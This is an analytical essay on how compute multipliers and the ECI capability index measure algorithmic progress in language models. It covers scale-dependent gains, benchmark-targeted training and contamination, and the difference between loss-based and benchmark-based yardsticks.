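There is good evidence that LSTMs and Transformers have different slopes, but the estimate of the gap at modern scales is close to a guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far in treating the experiments as conclusive evidence that progress to date has largely favoured large scales. The experiments establish this for only one major change, at small scale, and the result for the second major change comes from a formula.

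### The choice of reference recipe

If multipliers grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old recipe is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with the same recipe every year, using more compute each time. Its multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because its advantage over them increases with compute. Its multiplier over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, stays at 2, so the growth rate is zero.

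Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much compute LSTMs would need to match the new models, which grows even if researchers discover nothing. With the fitted exponents, growth of 63% a year corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. The second measures whether the new models are improving relative to a current alternative, and is more useful for predicting what a developer could do with a fixed budget.

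The zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models are worth a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates conflict, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, so the exponent is very uncertain. But if either study is even roughly right, the multiplier against dense Transformers would also grow as runs got larger.

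Some gains may instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites work which found that filtering training data helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, applying the 12-fold gain from better datasets, measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, to a frontier model would be risky. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones.

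The gains from training models to reason could follow the opposite pattern. A model has to solve some problems correctly before reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so, and Forethought cites evidence that small models improve less and level off sooner. Forethought thinks these gains probably grow with scale but knows of no study that measures how quickly. A reproduction of GPT-2 would show almost none of these gains.

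Scale dependence in the past could also be partly a result of growing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until compute catches up. But the paper also suggests that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train at large scale. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do now. The multipliers that researchers measure would then reflect what developers were trying to achieve as well as what was possible.

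### What this means for the index

Compute equivalents from the ECI also have a reference recipe, because dividing by a slope of 0.168 assumes that every model's recipe follows a line parallel to the average Llama line. If newer recipes have steeper slopes, the sixfold yearly reduction in compute is an average over the amounts of compute the frontier models used, and it would be too high for small models and too low for the largest.

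Scale dependence could help explain why controlled experiments and GPT-2 reproductions show much slower progress than the index. But the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues identify are too old to account for the sixfold rate. Most of the data behind that rate begin in 2023, after Transformers had replaced LSTMs in leading language models and the Chinchilla result was public. Any scale dependence that contributes to the rate would have to come from newer changes.

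The experiment on yearly recipes and datasets found a 1.57-fold gain a year at 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with sixfold at the frontier, where runs use around 10²⁵ FLOP or more. To explain the whole difference over that millionfold range, the slope of the line would have to rise a lot, by about 10% every year. The Llama slopes show no sign of such a rise, since the newest family has the lowest slope. Reasoning training and private data, which the experiment left out, probably account for much of the difference. Anson Ho also points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a gain that depends on scale.

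Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether the slope in their index changes over time. They would have needed to compare how much the best score rises each year at several fixed amounts of compute. The rise would be the same at every amount if the lines for different years were parallel, and larger at higher compute if the slope were steepening.

A published table lists yearly gains at 19 levels of compute. Grouping its entries by order of magnitude shows that the data are far from sufficient to determine whether a compute multiplier is the same at every scale.

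| Training compute (FLOP) | Number of levels | Median gain in score per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 7 | 0.3 | 0.1–1.6 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 7 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The highest median is at the highest compute, as expected if the slope steepens, but the medians below it do not rise steadily. The last row covers two overlapping levels with three models each, and these may be the same three models. The largest single gain, 1.6, is at the lowest level in the table.

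A proper test would need at least two recipes, one old and one new, each trained at three or more widely separated amounts of compute. Two points per recipe wouldn't be enough to distinguish a steep line from a curve, and a curve shared by both recipes could look like a change in slope if their compute ranges differed. All the models would also need scores on enough of the same benchmarks to be placed reliably on the index.

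The range of compute has to be wide. Suppose the true slopes were 0.168 for the older recipe and 0.20 for the newer one. Over a hundredfold range, the newer recipe would gain only 0.15 more on the index, which is less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone, yet the multiplier would grow 2.4-fold. Over a ten-thousandfold range, the extra gain would be about 0.3, large enough to detect with several models at each end.

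Developers rarely train an old recipe at a new scale, because they have no commercial reason to use frontier compute on a method they know is worse. They do train series of small models before a large one, so the leading companies may already have the small-scale data for each recipe. Putting those models on the index would require only benchmark scores and compute figures, provided the benchmarks were easy enough for the smallest models to score above chance.

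## Training aimed at the benchmark tasks

A developer can raise a model's index score by training it on text that resembles the benchmarks, even if the model barely improves at anything else. The higher score raises C, and the gain then shows up in the conversion as a better training recipe.

Suppose training aimed at the benchmark tasks raises a model's score from 50% to 57% on every benchmark without using extra compute. That gain corresponds to about 1.4 points on the public index for a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 3.5 points for one as gradual as WeirdML. At 4.0 points per unit of the natural log of compute, the model's compute equivalent would rise by a factor of 1.4 or 2.4, respectively.

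### Leaked questions, practice and better data

A leak happens when a benchmark's own questions end up in the training text. The model can then recite the answers, and its gain in score disappears on fresh questions. To prevent this, developers search for overlaps between the training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. One of those benchmarks was Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, and a model trained on the tasks that remain after such a search has still practised for it.

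Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call training aimed at benchmark tasks "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. Developers do it when they add instruction data to pre-training, rewrite text as questions and answers, or choose their data mixture by its benchmark results. Such training helps because answering in a particular format is a separate skill from knowing the answer. In an experiment in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model needed 70,000 training steps to become competent at completing statements of fact, 99,000 for multiple-choice questions, and 868,000 for a negated version of those questions.

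Better data can also help with tasks that nobody targeted, and it is hard to separate the effect of practice from general improvement. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 500 models, trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to training examples from ten benchmarks and by default kept the top tenth of the text. This gave a compute multiplier of 2.1 over Li and colleagues' DCLM-Baseline dataset and 4.7 over unfiltered text. Seven of the ten benchmarks are also in Ho and colleagues' index.

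When the researchers matched pages to 39 other benchmarks instead, their models still equalled or beat the baselines on the original ten, so part of the gain was general. But targeting the original ten gave models high scores on those benchmarks and weaker abilities elsewhere, and an index made up of those ten would not measure that weakness.

DCLM-Baseline isn't a neutral starting point either, because Li and colleagues chose the example texts for its filter by testing candidates on benchmarks. The texts they chose included a dataset for instruction training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "higher quality" datasets often do well because they contain more material that prepares models for the benchmark tasks. That could apply to the 12-fold gain from datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which was measured on easy question-answering benchmarks.

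### Newer and older models at equal compute

To measure the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They calculated each model's compute from its parameters and training tokens, and split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They then fitted

accuracy = r + a × max(0, ln F − c) + θN

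Here, r is the score from guessing, F is pre-training compute, and c is the log compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next they fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, which shrank the gap to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores still varied with compute after fine-tuning. The fitted line accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, compared with 94% before.

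The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the gap.

The best evidence against leaks as the main cause comes from changing the question format. In the completion format, the model's answer is the ending to which it assigns the highest probability, and the prompt doesn't list the options. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter.

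| Benchmark | Gap in completion format (points) | Gap in multiple choice (points) | Gap in multiple choice after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear advantage only when they had to pick a letter. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats.

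The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the gap vanished on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test, but shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. They suspect the practice data were a poor match, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. That supports their explanation, but the newer models may also be somewhat better at hard problems.

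### The effect on a compute multiplier

In the fitted equation, an older model needs exp(θ/a) times the compute to close a gap of θ. The paper doesn't calculate this multiplier, but the change in θ gives a rough estimate of how much it shrinks after fine-tuning. If a stayed the same, a tenfold compute saving on MMLU would fall to 10^(0.5/7.3), or about 1.2-fold. If fine-tuning halved a, the saving would be about 1.4-fold.

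Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far the newer models had moved the frontier of score against log compute. After fine-tuning, the area between the old and new frontiers was about one-sixth as large. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, this means dividing the logarithm of the compute saving by about six. A tenfold saving would become about 1.5-fold.

Uneven practice can distort the slope as well as the offset. Before fine-tuning, the older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less. The practice itself took very little compute. It also made a straight line of score against log compute fit much better, raising R² from 0.63 to 0.95. In a family with no practice, a large increase in compute can therefore appear to bring no improvement, as it did for the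 OPT models on MMLU.

Shrinking the ECI's sixfold yearly rate by these amounts would be a mistake. The main results cover two benchmarks and base models released by mid-2024, while the index includes coding and agent tasks and many reasoning models. The GSM8K adjustment may also remove real progress, because a model trained on 600,000 maths problems learns mathematics as well as a format.

Equal scores at equal compute can also hide some progress. Llama 3 8B scored close to Llama 2 70B with similar compute, although Meta had trained it on far more text than was optimal for its size. By the Chinchilla formula for loss, Llama 3 8B should have needed roughly twice the compute of an optimally sized model to reach the same loss.

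Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, later applied the same idea to reasoning training. They point out that the result of the adjustment depends on the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model earns a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

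In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. The gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel trained every model with reinforcement learning on maths problems, although versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from reasoning training come from familiarity with the task. But developers also used reinforcement learning on maths problems to produce several of the fine-tuned versions, so the base model may have caught up by receiving much the same training. In either case, the base model needed only one labelled example to catch up, so the 27-point gap is a poor guide to how much pre-training compute the better training recipe had replaced.

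A common adjustment to the whole index would be affordable for open models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 H100 hours on fine-tuning, which would cost about $30,000 at $3 an hour. But outsiders can't give most frontier models the same fine-tuning, because the developers don't release the weights.

### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of targeted training in their own index. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had published a score on it, and compared capability scores fitted to these benchmarks with scores fitted to the rest. They used nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 onwards to keep the two groups similar in difficulty.

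Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this difference small, about a sixth of a year's progress, although at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. They don't convert it into compute, but at their average slope it corresponds to about twice as much compute, or exp(0.12/0.168). The slopes of individual Llama families give 1.8 to 2.7 times as much.

They then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. That frequency, the p-value, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark fixed the scale, and averaged 0.22. They found no statistically significant evidence of targeting or selective reporting.

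The test would probably miss a real effect of about 0.12, because with so few benchmarks, random splits often produce gaps of that size. If the noise is roughly normal and the average p-value is two-sided, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.31 units. That corresponds to a compute factor between 0.65 and 6.4, so the data are consistent with both no inflation and sixfold inflation.

A bias would inflate the yearly rate only if it grew over time, because a constant one would cancel out. If the whole 0.12 had built up over the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would account for 0.05 of the 0.297 units that recipes gained each year. Removing it would lower the yearly saving from about sixfold to a little over fourfold.

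The comparison would also miss practice that helps on both groups of benchmarks. For example, training on coding tasks could raise scores on both SWE-bench Verified, which is in the reported group, and GSO-Bench, a test of software optimisation in the other group. The comparison covers only recent benchmarks, so it excludes MMLU and GSM8K, where the fine-tuning experiment found its largest effects. The two results are therefore compatible, because developers may do little to target individual benchmarks while giving their models a lot of practice on the general kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

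### Loss or benchmark scores as the yardstick

The same pair of recipes can have very different multipliers on loss and on benchmarks. Loss is an average over every token of some held-out text, while a benchmark score depends only on the answers to the benchmark's questions.

Suppose 1% of the held-out tokens come from questions and answers, and a new dataset lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss falls by only 0.005. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the modern Transformer, a model with a loss of 3.3 would get the same improvement from 4% more compute. Yet the same dataset might raise the model's score on a multiple-choice test from chance level to a respectable one.

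The difference between the two yardsticks caused a misunderstanding over Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* republished an argument by Beren, who noted that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 with practically the same architecture and training setup. Beren attributed almost all of the improvement to a larger dataset that was much closer to the skills people test. The person who shared it cited the ablations in support.

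A commenter objected that the ablations suggest the opposite. In the first version of the paper, changes other than data accounted for all but about a factor of three of the 22,000-fold gain. But the commenter added that both figures concern loss, and that better data may affect loss much less than it affects task performance, so little can be inferred from them about how much data contributes to benchmark scores.

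A co-author of the paper replied that the team never claimed that data filled the remaining gap. Their multipliers are defined by loss, whose relation to task performance is poorly understood. The multipliers also can't capture instruction training and several other important innovations. The person who shared the argument then corrected the post.

Beren's claim is about benchmarks and the ablation results are about loss, so both could be right. Forethought likewise separates progress on pre-training loss from progress on tasks, and treats loss as the narrower question and the one with the most historical data. Multipliers measured on loss therefore can't show how much of the rise in an index score came from data.

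People in the same discussion also disagreed about whether gains from targeted data should count as progress. Beren compares recent models to a child raised entirely to prepare for one exam. One reply was that such gains still count. Another was that companies could keep choosing valuable skills and building training data for each until they had automated much of the economy. A model trained this way would really have those skills, but it might lack other abilities that come with reaching the same score through scale.
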